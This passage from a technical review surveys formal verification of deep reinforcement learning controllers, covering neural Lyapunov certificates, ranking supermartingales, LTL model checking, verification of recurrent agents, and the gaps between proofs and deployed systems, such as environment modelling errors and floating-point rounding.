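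The longest series in the study had five stages. The times below are cumulative and count the fastest successful attempt at each stage.

| Stage | Starting positions | Successes | Time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within ±3 m | 2 of 5 | 1.0 hours |
| 2 | Within ±5 m | 5 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 3 | Within ±7 m | 5 of 5 | 2.5 hours |
| 4 | Within ±9 m | 5 of 5 | 3.6 hours |
| 5 | Within ±11 m | 5 of 5 | 5.7 hours |

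Composition works better than a single certificate, which never got beyond 3 metres. But the 5.7-hour total is a best case that requires running several attempts at once and keeping the first that succeeds. With the slowest attempt at the last stage, the total was 9.1 hours. In ten series that went from ±2 to ±4 metres, the second stage alone took between 1.6 and 5.8 hours.

The verified controller is also quite different from an ordinary DRL policy. It consists of five small networks and a switching rule. PPO produced the initial policy, but the loop then retrained it together with V on the certificate penalties instead of the reward. The proof therefore shows that a policy with this guarantee exists and can be found, but not that the PPO policy had it. Starting positions are at most 11 metres away in each direction, far short of the original benchmark's 150 metres. The designer has to choose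 the intermediate squares, and the team names better ways of choosing them as future work.

### Stability proofs with bound propagation

Much of the other work on neural Lyapunov functions uses bound propagation instead of an SMT solver like Marabou. *Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) was an important step, and Li and colleagues take their method for discrete-time systems from it. The survey by Marzari and colleagues labels this method ready for trained reinforcement learning policies. That label is accurate for checking a finished certificate, but the 2024 work trained its controllers together with their certificates.

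The method deals with a practical difficulty. α,β-CROWN checks a condition over a box of states, but a certificate rarely holds everywhere in a box. Near the edges V may rise, or the next state may lie outside. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and ask the tool to prove, for every state x in the box, that at least one of these statements is true:

- V(x) ≥ ρ.
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is also in the box.

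If V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, every run that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there and converges to the equilibrium. Like β in a reach-while-avoid certificate, the level ρ marks off the states that must satisfy the decrease condition.

In continuous time, the condition concerns the rate at which V changes, and Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the equilibrium. If V falls fast enough wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂, and no run with V ≤ c₂ can leave the box, then every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time. This proves that runs reach a small region, not that they converge to a point, but reaching the region is the more useful result for a designer with a liveness requirement.

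The tutorial also describes certified training, an alternative to learning from individual counterexamples. CEGIS often needs a carefully chosen starting point, and the networks it produces can be hard to verify. Certified training uses boxes instead of points as samples. For each box, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the condition holds. This bound is differentiable, so training can raise it directly, and the program splits boxes where the bound stays negative. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six state variables, the controller and certificate were again trained together, and the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one from CEGIS. This is the only speed comparison in the tutorial, which does not give the underlying times or network sizes.

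Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, leave the closed loop as it is and train only V. Their tool lists all the regions within which no neuron of V switches, so that V is linear there, and checks them in parallel:

- V is positive throughout a region if it is positive at the corners, because a linear function takes its smallest value at a corner. The equilibrium, where V must be zero, is the one exception.
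- V has a constant slope in the region, so its rate of change depends only on how the system moves. The tool needs bounds on the dynamics alone, whereas α,β-CROWN has to bound V and the dynamics together.

One of their examples is a two-variable system without a controller that is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A candidate V with eight neurons divides the area into 16 regions, separated by eight lines that all pass through the equilibrium. The lines meet there because V has its minimum at the equilibrium, and a piecewise-linear function can have an isolated minimum only at a corner. Ten of the regions contain violations, which serve as counterexamples in the next round of training.

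Yarbrough and colleagues report that their tool lists the regions of a network more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. The speed-up applies only to listing regions, not the whole proof, but they report that it helped them prove stability for systems that other verifiers could not handle. They also show that checking whether V is positive away from the equilibrium is co-NP-complete, so a violation is easy to confirm, but proving there is none is as hard as proving an ordinary verification query UNSAT. Larger networks can still have far too many regions to list.

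Rounding errors can decide the result at the equilibrium, because V and its rate of change are both zero there. Hyperlyve excludes a box that extends 10⁻⁶ from the equilibrium in each direction, which its developers say is 100 to 10,000 times smaller than in competing tools. A proof must also ensure that runs stay in the area checked, for instance by considering only runs that start in a region V ≤ ρ lying entirely inside it.

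Because Hyperlyve does not alter the controller, it could in principle certify a policy as reinforcement learning produced it. However, its stability theorem applies only if the closed loop is continuously differentiable. A policy with hyperbolic tangent activations can meet this condition, but a ReLU policy generally has kinks where its neurons switch, so the theorem does not cover policies like the retrained Aurora or the docking controller.

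## Random environments and richer temporal specifications

Suppose the vehicle's motor engages with probability 0.1 at each step. If it engages, the vehicle moves as before. Otherwise, the vehicle stays where it is. From a distance of 3, one successful move takes it to its goal of 2. The chance that the motor fails n times in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% for 10 steps, 0.5% for 50 and 0.003% for 100. This chance approaches zero as n grows, so the vehicle reaches the goal with probability 1, or "almost surely".

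The earlier methods cannot prove this because a transition relation lists the steps that are possible but not how likely they are. Under this relation the motor may never engage, so the run 3, 3, 3, … is a lasso and no ranking function exists. But that run has probability zero, so it does not refute the almost-sure property. Refuting the property requires a set of runs with positive probability. For example, if the motor can also burn out for good, with probability 0.01 at each step, the vehicle arrives with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. The designer then has to ask for arrival "with probability at least p".

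A fairness assumption would partly solve the problem, because the motor engages again and again with probability 1. But the assumption doesn't give a probability for the version that can burn out, or an expected arrival time.

A certificate has to require a fixed minimum amount of progress, as it did without randomness, because a system with some chance of success at every attempt may still fail forever with positive probability. If wear reduces the motor's chance of engaging to 1/4 at the first attempt, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the probability that it never engages is 3/4 · 8/9 · 15/16 · …, which equals 1/2.

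### Ranking supermartingales

A ranking supermartingale is a ranking function whose value only has to fall on average. It is a function V with V(x) ≥ 0 for every state and, for some fixed ε > 0,

E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the goal.

E is the average over the random outcomes of one step. The randomness may come from the environment or from a policy that chooses its actions at random.

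For a vehicle starting at 10, let V be the number of successful moves it still needs, initially 4. Each attempt lowers V by 1 with probability 0.1, so the expected decrease per step is ε = 0.1. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, prove that the expected number of steps to the goal is at most V(x₀)/ε. Here the bound is 40, which is the exact expected number. The simpler choice V = d also works but gives a bound of 200.

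The proof is short. Let T be the number of steps until the run reaches the goal. A step lowers the expected value of V by at least ε if the run has not yet arrived, so over n steps the total fall is at least

ε · (P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)).

V starts at V(x₀) and cannot become negative, so the sum in brackets never exceeds V(x₀)/ε. As n grows, this sum approaches the expected value of T, which is therefore also at most V(x₀)/ε. Because this expected value is finite, the run arrives with probability 1.

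The certificate also bounds the chance of a late arrival, since P(T ≥ t) is at most V(x₀)/(εt). For the vehicle, this bound gives at most a 10% chance of needing 400 steps or more. The true chance is below one in a trillion, so the bound can be very loose.

Checking the condition is harder than before, because E[V(x′)] averages a neural network over infinitely many possible disturbances. Sampling some disturbances would only give an estimate. Lechner and colleagues solve the problem in two steps:

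1. They lay a grid over the states so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. The environment, the policy and V have Lipschitz constants L_f, L_π and L_V, which limit how fast their outputs can change. Moving by τ changes V(x) by at most L_V · τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ. If V falls by more than the sum of these two amounts at every grid point, it falls at every state in between.
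2. To bound the average at a grid point, they divide the disturbances into cells. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on V(x′) for each cell, and the bounds are then combined according to the cells' probabilities.

If the check fails at a grid point, the program draws more samples there and continues training V. The two test tasks were a linear system and an inverted pendulum, each with two state variables and random disturbances. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. They were trained with PPO, with a penalty to keep their Lipschitz constants small, and stayed fixed while the program trained V. The method proved that both systems reach a small region around their targets with probability 1. It took 559 seconds for the linear system and 176 seconds for the pendulum.

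Lechner and colleagues conclude that the system also stays in the region by assuming that no disturbance can push it out. The main limitation is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Reaching the goal with probability at least p

The same researchers' follow-up, *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), looks for a policy that reaches a target without entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p from every initial state. The certificate for this is a reach-avoid supermartingale. With M = 1/(1 − p), the conditions are:

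- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x.
- V(x) ≥ M for every unsafe state x.
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ M.

The levels 1 and M correspond to β and α in a reach-while-avoid certificate. Under that certificate, no run can climb from the lower level to the higher one, whereas this certificate only limits the probability of such a climb. With probability 1, a run eventually reaches the goal or V reaches M. V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so its expected value when the first of these happens is at most 1. If V reached M with a probability above 1/M, that expected value would be greater than 1. The probability is therefore at most 1/M, which is 1 − p.

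For the motor that can burn out, let V be 1 at a distance of 3, 0 at the goal and 10 after a burnout. From a distance of 3, the expected next value is

0.89 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 + 0.01 · 10 = 0.99.

V falls by 0.01 on average, so M = 10 proves that the vehicle arrives with probability at least 90%. Any M below 11 would work, which means certificates of this form can prove every p below the true probability of 10/11.

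### Finite models and sampling

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bacci and Parker instead divide the states into finitely many regions and build a probabilistic model of the moves between them. Because a region contains many states, it can have several possible successors even when the random outcome is fixed. The model checker therefore computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all choices of successor.

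The tightness of the bounds on the probability of arrival depends on the regions. If the cuts are at 2, 3, 5 and 9, every successful move takes the unreliable vehicle to the next region, so both bounds are 1. If a single region covers all distances above 2 and up to 4, it has the same spurious loop as before, so the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, which gives no information.

Simulation needs no abstraction, but its guarantees hold only with a stated confidence. Suppose a policy succeeds in each of 459 independent random runs. If its true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of this result would be below 1%, so the designer can be 99% confident that the rate is lower than 1%. This confidence describes how often the sampling procedure gives a correct bound, whereas the p in a reach-avoid certificate describes how often the system succeeds.

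A sampled guarantee also covers only starts drawn from the same distribution, whereas a certificate holds for every individual start. The docking policy with two layers of 64 neurons docked in 100% of 4,000 simulated runs. If 100% means no failures, its failure rate is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. Because every simulation has to stop at some point, this bound applies only to docking within the limit of 2,000 steps.

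### Linear temporal logic

The properties so far have had simple forms, such as "never bad" or "eventually good". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977, can express more complicated requirements. It adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The two most important are □, "always from now on", and ◇, "now or at some later point". Three formulas show how they combine:

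- ◇ good: the run reaches a good state.
- □◇ good: at every point, a good state is still to come, so the run visits good states infinitely often.
- □(request → ◇ answer): an answer eventually follows every request.

whiRL 2.0 used the second formula as its definition of liveness. A ranking function V proves this formula if V satisfies the ranking conditions at every state. V may increase when the run leaves the goal, but it must then decrease until the run returns.

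Checking the third formula requires memory, because the current state does not show whether an earlier request is still open. An automaton, a small machine that reads the run one state at a time, can provide this memory. Here it has two states, "idle" and "waiting". An unanswered request moves it to "waiting", and an answer moves it back. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is idle infinitely often. An automaton that accepts a run if it visits marked states infinitely often is called a Büchi automaton.

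*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often. The automaton for this task has three states. It stays in the first until the robot visits one office and in the second until the robot visits the other, then passes through a marked third state before starting again. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton of this general kind.

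To verify a policy, the designer combines the automaton with the closed loop and checks whether every run visits marked states infinitely often. Each state of the combined system pairs a system state with an automaton state. In an unrolled query, each copy of the policy needs extra variables for the automaton's state, and a loop counts only if both parts of the pair return to their earlier values. A certificate must assign a value V to every pair. For the request formula, V must fall by at least ε whenever the automaton is waiting, and it may jump when an answer arrives.

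The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can also be exponentially larger than the original system, which makes formal verification intractable for systems with many variables or long horizons.

### Supermartingales for temporal formulas

In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) presented the first supermartingale certificates for LTL and the slightly larger class of ω-regular properties, which are those that finite automata reading infinite sequences can express. The certificates prove that a random system satisfies a property with probability 1. They use Streett conditions, which have the form "if the run visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often".

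A suitable certificate is a non-negative function V that, on average, falls by at least ε at states in A outside B, may rise by a bounded amount at states in B, and does not rise anywhere else. If a run visits B only finitely often, V can rise on average only finitely many times. Because V cannot fall below zero, with probability 1 the run also visits A only finitely often.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended this from probability 1 to a probability of at least p. In 2026, *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* relaxed the requirement that V never be negative, which made automated searches for certificates succeed substantially more often.

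These methods do not yet solve the problem for DRL policies. The search algorithms of Abate and colleagues and of Henzinger and colleagues both need polynomial descriptions of the system and its controller, and a ReLU network is not a polynomial. The definitions would still apply to a neural policy, but finding and checking V would need techniques like the grid of Lechner and colleagues.

### Extracting a finite policy first

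In *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) replace the network with a table to avoid reasoning about the network itself. They divide the state space into small boxes and run the network on five random states in each box. If at least four give the same action, the whole box gets that action. Otherwise they sample again. For continuous actions they use the average. In 500 test episodes each, the extracted policies earned rewards similar to those of the networks.

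The program then computes which boxes can follow each box and passes the resulting finite system to Spot, an existing LTL tool. If only some states in a box satisfy a condition in the formula, the program makes a separate copy of the box for each case. Tora, in the table below, is a cart on springs with a rotating arm.

| System | Formula | Boxes | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | □(position = 0.2 → speed > 0.01) | 1.2 million | Proved | 2,687 s |
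| Mountain car | ◇(position > 0.5) | 1.2 million | Proved | 2,691 s |
| Pendulum | □(angle within ±π/2) | 728 | Proved | 5 s |
| Pendulum | □(angle < 0 → ◇ angular velocity > 0) | 728 | Not proved | 6 s |
| Tora | □(all four variables within ±2) | 1.0 million | Proved for 24 steps only | 2,731 s |
| Four-car platoon | □(all gaps > 0) | 9,721 | Proved | 154 s |

The method failed to prove only one formula, which was the only request-and-answer formula tested. Jin, Wang and Zhang attribute the failure to unreal paths that the boxes introduced. The other formulas are safety properties or a simple "eventually", which other methods can handle too. Each proof starts from a single box, which for the mountain car is only 0.0001 wide in position and in speed. The proofs hold for the extracted policy, but the original network may choose a different action somewhere in a box, and five samples can easily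 miss it.

### Agents with memory

A recurrent network keeps a memory that it updates at every step, so its action can depend on all its observations so far. The state of the closed loop must therefore include this memory. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify systems of one or more agents with such memory against LTL formulas in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. Their environments may have several possible next states but assign no probabilities to them, so a formula must hold on every run.

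The verification problem is decidable for formulas with a fixed time limit and undecidable in general. A bounded formula reduces to linear inequalities about particular future steps. For example, "good within three steps" means good after one, two or three steps. A mixed-integer program can check these inequalities, and its size grows linearly with the number of steps.

One approach to formulas without a time limit combines bounded search, lasso search and invariants. It accepts any LTL formula but often returns "unknown", and it can prove "eventually" properties only if one fixed number of steps is enough for every run to satisfy them.

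Memory adds a new source of imprecision. One of their examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and a memory z that starts at 0 and changes as follows:

z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z).

The second term is never smaller than the first, and z stays at 0 forever. But interval arithmetic allows the first term to be 1 while the second is 0, so its upper limit for z rises by 1 at every step. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use bound propagation as a quick first attempt. If it fails, they solve the exact program, using the computed bounds to fix as many neurons as possible in advance.

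They compared this combination with two earlier methods on a lunar lander in random wind, which the model treats as non-deterministic. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The table gives the time in seconds each method took to decide whether the lander's angle is within π/30 after a given number of steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Steps | RNSVerify (2019) | Exact program alone (2023) | Combined method |
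|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | Time-out | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement over the exact program as about an order of magnitude at larger numbers of steps, but their figures show a factor of about four at ten steps. The improvement is much larger in the first few steps, where bound propagation alone is sometimes enough to give an answer.

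For properties without a time limit, they tested whether policies that balance a pole on a cart always keep the pole's angle and the cart's position within limits. For each of four angle limits, they proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons does so, in at most 12 seconds, and that a policy with a single layer of 16 does not, in under 3 seconds. For a single layer of 32, they proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser ones, which the proof for the strictest limit already covers. All these results are for piecewise-linear approximations of the real equations of motion.

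The liveness test checked whether a pendulum always swings up eventually. For the policy with two recurrent layers of 10 neurons, three of the four queries timed out. The lasso algorithm, as printed, can also report false loops. It reports a loop if the set of states reachable after t steps overlaps an earlier set, but two different runs can cause such an overlap. For the reliable vehicle with a goal of 2 or less, the set [5, 10] overlaps the next set, [3, 5.5], so the algorithm would report a violation although every run reaches the goal. The paper's text correctly defines a lasso as a single path, and the program may implement that definition, but any refutation of the pendulum property can be trusted only if it does.

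The most complex formulas concern two or four agents moving among landmarks, with time limits of up to nine steps on each operator. One formula requires the first agent to keep returning to a landmark (□◇), and the other requires it to reach a landmark and stay there (◇□). The printed results have the agent staying at a landmark but not returning to one, which is impossible because staying implies returning. The two formulas were probably swapped, in which case the agent keeps returning but does not stay. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the time limit, even though each policy had only two recurrent layers of eight neurons.

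## What a proof about a policy covers

An UNSAT answer applies only to one set of network weights, one transition relation and one formula for the violation, usually assuming exact arithmetic. The deployed system can differ in all of these respects.

### The verified network and the deployed one

Eliyahu and colleagues modified all three of their policies before verifying them. They retrained Aurora with ReLU neurons and removed the randomness from Pensieve and DeepRM. Pensieve's original network gives each resolution a probability, but their version always picks the resolution with the highest score. They say that their negative results concern these variants and also depend on the training data and the length of training.

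Removing randomness from a policy can make it look worse or better than it is. Suppose a random policy picks the lowest resolution with probability 60% whenever the connection is fast. The deterministic version picks it every time, which gives a counterexample of any length, but the random policy would pick it eight times in a row in only 1.7% of cases. Now suppose a policy picks an unsafe action with probability 1%. The deterministic version never picks it and passes the check, but over 500 steps the random policy would pick it at least once with probability 99.3%.

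Eliyahu and colleagues defend the restriction to deterministic policies on the grounds that some deterministic policy is always optimal in the standard model of reinforcement learning, where the policy sees the full state. But a trained network is rarely optimal, and they acknowledge that randomness can help a suboptimal policy escape from a bad situation.

A simpler answer is to deploy the verified variant. The ReLU version of Aurora earned similar rewards to the original, so a designer would lose little by using it. The proof would then cover the deployed network until someone retrained it. Similar rewards don't justify applying the proof to the original network, because Amir and colleagues found Aurora networks that earned similar rewards but failed in different ways.

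Eliyahu and colleagues also suggest adding a system's manual override rules to the transition relation, so that the query covers the whole controller.

### Errors in the environment model

A correct proof can fail to describe the real system because the transition relation leaves something out. The ranking proof for the vehicle relies on the distance falling by at least 0.5 at every step outside the goal, which is a distance of 2 or less. Suppose a current can also push the real vehicle back by up to 0.5 per step. From a distance of 2.5, the vehicle moves forward by 0.75 and the current pushes it back by 0.5, so the distance falls by only 0.25. With the current included in the transition relation, the query for a decrease of less than 0.5 is SAT.

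A smaller ε doesn't rescue the proof. Against the strongest current, the distance falls by

0.5(d − 1) − 0.5 = 0.5(d − 2),

which approaches zero as the vehicle nears the goal. The property itself is also false. From 10, the distances are 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, and the vehicle never reaches 2. Because the distance keeps falling, there is no loop outside the goal either. The lasso queries are therefore UNSAT for every k, while the k-induction queries are SAT for every k. A designer who forgot the current would have a valid proof that the vehicle arrives within 16 steps, although the real vehicle might never arrive.

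The property still holds in weaker currents, but the proven bound quickly becomes loose. The table shows the number of steps from a distance of 10.

| Strongest current | Largest usable ε | Proven bound | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 32 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 80 | 6 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 800 | 9 |
| 0.5 | none | none | never arrives |

The designer can also relax the goal. With a current of up to 0.5 and a goal of reaching a distance of 2.1 or less, the distance falls by at least 0.05 at every step outside the goal, which proves arrival within 158 steps.

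Modeling sensor errors requires separate variables for the true distance, which the environment updates, and the reading, which the policy receives. If the reading can be too small by 1, the vehicle may move 0.5 too slowly, which has the same effect as the current of 0.5. If the reading can be too large by 1, a vehicle at 5 may move to 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625. The earlier safety proof that a vehicle starting between 5 and 10 never gets closer than 1 therefore doesn't cover this error.

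The usual remedy is to verify the policy against a range of currents and sensor errors. The proof then covers every environment within that range, including environments that change from step to step. But each uncertain quantity adds variables to the query, and a wider range produces more spurious counterexamples. In Bacci and colleagues' car-following task, even small sensor errors sharply reduced the number of policies their method could prove safe.

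Choosing the range is a separate problem, as Lin and colleagues' study of aircraft taxiing shows. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on a set of test images and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. They proved the controller safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors, but it was unsafe with bounds that covered 99.7%. With different steering settings, the controller was still safe at 99.7%.

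The remaining 0.32% may matter in practice. If the camera took ten images per second, a 20-second run would include 200 images, and on average 0.64 of them would have an error outside the bounds. One large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, because the proof assumes the worst permitted error at every moment. However, the test images came from a flight simulator, and errors on a real runway could be larger.

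Simulation cannot adequately replace this worst-case analysis. In a second study, on a rover that must avoid obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each state on a grid, with random sensor errors. The simulations missed many states from which the worst errors would cause a collision.

Worst-case methods err in the opposite direction, by flagging some safe states as possibly unsafe. In a simplified version of the rover task over 2.5 seconds, the region where the established tool NNV 2.0 could not rule out a collision was more than three times as large as the region where Lin and colleagues' method could not. The additional states are false alarms if Lin and colleagues' method is correct, but that method relies on an approximate numerical solution on a grid.

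Marzari and colleagues consider environment uncertainty an open problem in the field. Real environments also change over time, and it is unclear whether a guarantee should apply to the policy alone, to one closed loop of policy and environment, or to a set of possible environments.

### Choosing the property

The numbers in a property are often somewhat arbitrary. For Aurora, conditions count as excellent only if no latency ratio exceeds 1.01. If the smallest delay so far is 50 milliseconds, a delay of 50.5 milliseconds is within this limit and one of 50.6 is not. The proof does not cover a state if even one of its last ten readings is 50.6 milliseconds.

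A poor policy can also satisfy a property. For example, Aurora lowers its rate to the minimum under excellent conditions, which still meets the requirement that it eventually change its rate.

The published descriptions of one proven DeepRM property conflict, so a reader cannot tell from them which situation the proof covers. Eliyahu and colleagues define the property as scheduling a job when half of the cluster is in use and five small jobs are waiting. Their results section instead describes it as scheduling a single large job on a free cluster, which is a different property on their list that they report as violated. Amir and colleagues later summarised it as a free cluster with small jobs.

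The numbers in a property are less arbitrary if they come from a search for the point where the property begins to fail, which Yang and colleagues call a breakpoint. Their tool Reinfier uses binary search, as whiRL 2.0 does, but speeds it up with the values in each counterexample. Suppose a designer wants to find the lowest speed limit that the vehicle always respects. If checking a limit of 2.5 produces a counterexample with a speed of 4, the search can skip every limit between 2.5 and 4.

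The search finds the limit itself instead of giving a yes-or-no answer for an arbitrary one. But each step requires a full verification, and the amount of computation rises quickly when several numbers are unknown. Yang and colleagues therefore vary only one number when they measure during training how far a policy is from satisfying a property.

Signal temporal logic (STL), an extension of LTL for real-valued quantities, is another way to get more than a yes or no. Manganaris and colleagues explain that an STL formula assigns each run a number that measures how clearly the run satisfies or violates the requirement. For "the distance falls to 2 or below within four steps", this number is 2 minus the smallest distance in those steps. The vehicle's run from 10 gets down to 1.5625, so it satisfies the requirement by 0.4375, and a designer can see that it would also have met a slightly stricter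 goal.

Formal properties are still easier to examine than the alternatives, because other people can at least check what a written formula requires. Manganaris and colleagues point out that asking a system to behave "as desired" is ambiguous until someone expresses the request in a formal model. Reward functions and demonstrations are ambiguous too, and a policy can earn a high reward in ways its designer never intended.

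### Rounding errors in the verifier and the controller

Most verifiers reason about networks as if computers used exact real numbers, but both the verifier and the deployed network round their results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find errors in "proved" results. They worked with image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. The property was that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. Their search had three steps:

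1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the property. Changing the brightness factor by another 0.0000001 or less would have made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer.
3. They added tiny random changes to the result until the real program gave a different answer.

Such borderline images must exist for any continuous network that passes the check for some image and does not give every image the same label, because its safety margin takes every small positive value somewhere between that image and one with a different label. Jia and Rinard searched for counterexamples to five implementations of the same network, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. Each implementation rounds differently, so each needs its own search. They also constructed networks for which CROWN, a bound-propagation method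 that α,β-CROWN builds on, gives a wrong result.

These attacks need carefully chosen inputs, but a policy can approach a boundary without an attacker. When the vehicle starts at a distance of 10, its distance eventually rounds to exactly 1 in double-precision arithmetic. The property "the distance is always greater than 1" is therefore false for the program, even though the proof is correct in exact arithmetic.

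Small margins are a particular concern for certificates. The docking certificates by Mandal and colleagues had to fall by only 0.0000001 per step, which is less than the gap between 1 and the next single-precision number. Rounding could therefore cancel the proven decrease if the deployed policy used single precision. Mandal and colleagues trained for a much larger decrease, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

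Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting a verifier's settings cannot solve the problem of floating-point rounding errors. The verifier has to include safe bounds on these errors, both in its own calculations and in the deployed program. Another option is a quantised network, which avoids floating-point arithmetic.

### Checking an UNSAT answer

An UNSAT answer provides no counterexample to check by running the network, but the verifier can produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this ability to Marabou.

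Suppose the query is whether the vehicle's speed can be 5 or more, and the verifier splits the neuron into its two cases. If the neuron is active, the policy consists of three equations:

- u − 0.5r = 0
- r − z = 0
- z − d + 1 = 0

Multiplying the three equations by 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and adding them gives u − 0.5d + 0.5 = 0. But if u is at least 5 and d is at most 10, the left side is at least 0.5, so this case is impossible. The three multipliers are the proof, and the checker only has to multiply and add. Farkas' lemma, a standard result, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints like these contradict each other. If the neuron is inactive, r is 0, so the first equation gives a speed of 0.

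The full proof is a tree that records each split and has a set of multipliers at every leaf. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the original query, that each split covers both cases, and that the multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction.

The study tested this on 180 queries about ACAS Xu, of which Marabou answered 113 with UNSAT. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected only 77 leaves and accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, confirmed each rejected leaf as UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of the proofs contained errors.

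However, the proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before proof production starts. The researchers also had to switch off some of Marabou's techniques for tightening bounds. Two years later, proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

The checker could itself contain a mistake. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with Imarabou, a checker for Marabou's proof trees. Its developers built it in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them, so that they could verify the checker too.

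Proof size is a harder problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proofs can need a lot of memory even for small networks, because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Unrolled queries make this worse. Recent work, including *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), tries to shorten the proofs, but a method that always produced short ones would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

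Running several verifiers on the same query is less demanding than checking a proof, and Yang and colleagues recommend using multiple methods. If the verifiers disagree, that is a warning of a possible error. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a checked proof because they may all mishandle rounding errors in the same way. Neither comparing verifiers nor checking a proof detects an encoding mistake like the one reported for Aurora.

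### Limits by size and architecture

Closed-loop proofs still concern small networks. In 2025, Lin and colleagues analyzed a simplified rover task whose controller has two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Their analysis rules out a collision for up to 2.5 seconds from starting states outside the computed danger region, even with sensor errors. The network was trained to imitate another controller, so it is not strictly a reinforcement learning policy.

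In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported a proof for a larger policy, with three hidden layers of 200 neurons. The policy controls Tora, the cart with a rotating arm, and the proof shows that the system always stays in a safe region. Larger examples may exist, but without standard benchmarks it is hard to tell which is the largest.

Proofs about single decisions involve larger networks but guarantee less. Yang and colleagues proved that their pendulum policy, which has hidden layers of 300 and 400 neurons, does not apply a large torque when the pendulum is almost upright. This property concerns only one decision, so the proof does not show that the pendulum ever becomes upright or stays there.

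For policies that use camera images, researchers often leave the image network out of the proof. In the taxiing study, measured error bounds replaced that network. This avoids having to define every possible runway image, but the guarantee depends on those measurements.

Marzari and colleagues identify the set of possible memory states as the main difficulty in verifying recurrent policies. Only some combinations of memory values can result from a real history of observations, but existing approximations usually include impossible combinations too, which leads to false alarms. Researchers can replace the memory with a finite set of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. Hosseini and colleagues did verify some recurrent policies, though these had at most 32 neurons per layer.

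Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, raise two further problems. Their attention mechanism is not piecewise linear, so methods designed for ReLU networks do not apply directly. They also process histories of varying length. The survey's only entry for transformers covers single decisions, and Marzari and colleagues mark it as not ready for reinforcement learning.

The number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. For agents that cooperate but act on their own observations, Marzari and colleagues propose checking each agent separately. The team fails verification if any one agent can choose an unsafe action. These checks can run in parallel, but they can miss failures that arise only from a combination of actions. For example, two robots may each be allowed to enter a narrow doorway but collide if they enter at the same time. Marzari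 and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough.

Manganaris and colleagues argue that the complexity that makes modern robot policies useful also limits confidence in them. One response is to leave the large policy unverified and add a small safety mechanism, often called a shield, that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Only the shield and its model of the environment then need a proof. According to Marzari and colleagues, shields have worked mainly in small environments with finitely many states. Yang and colleagues add that the replacement actions can reduce performance, and a shield that keeps stopping a robot may prevent it from ever reaching its goal.
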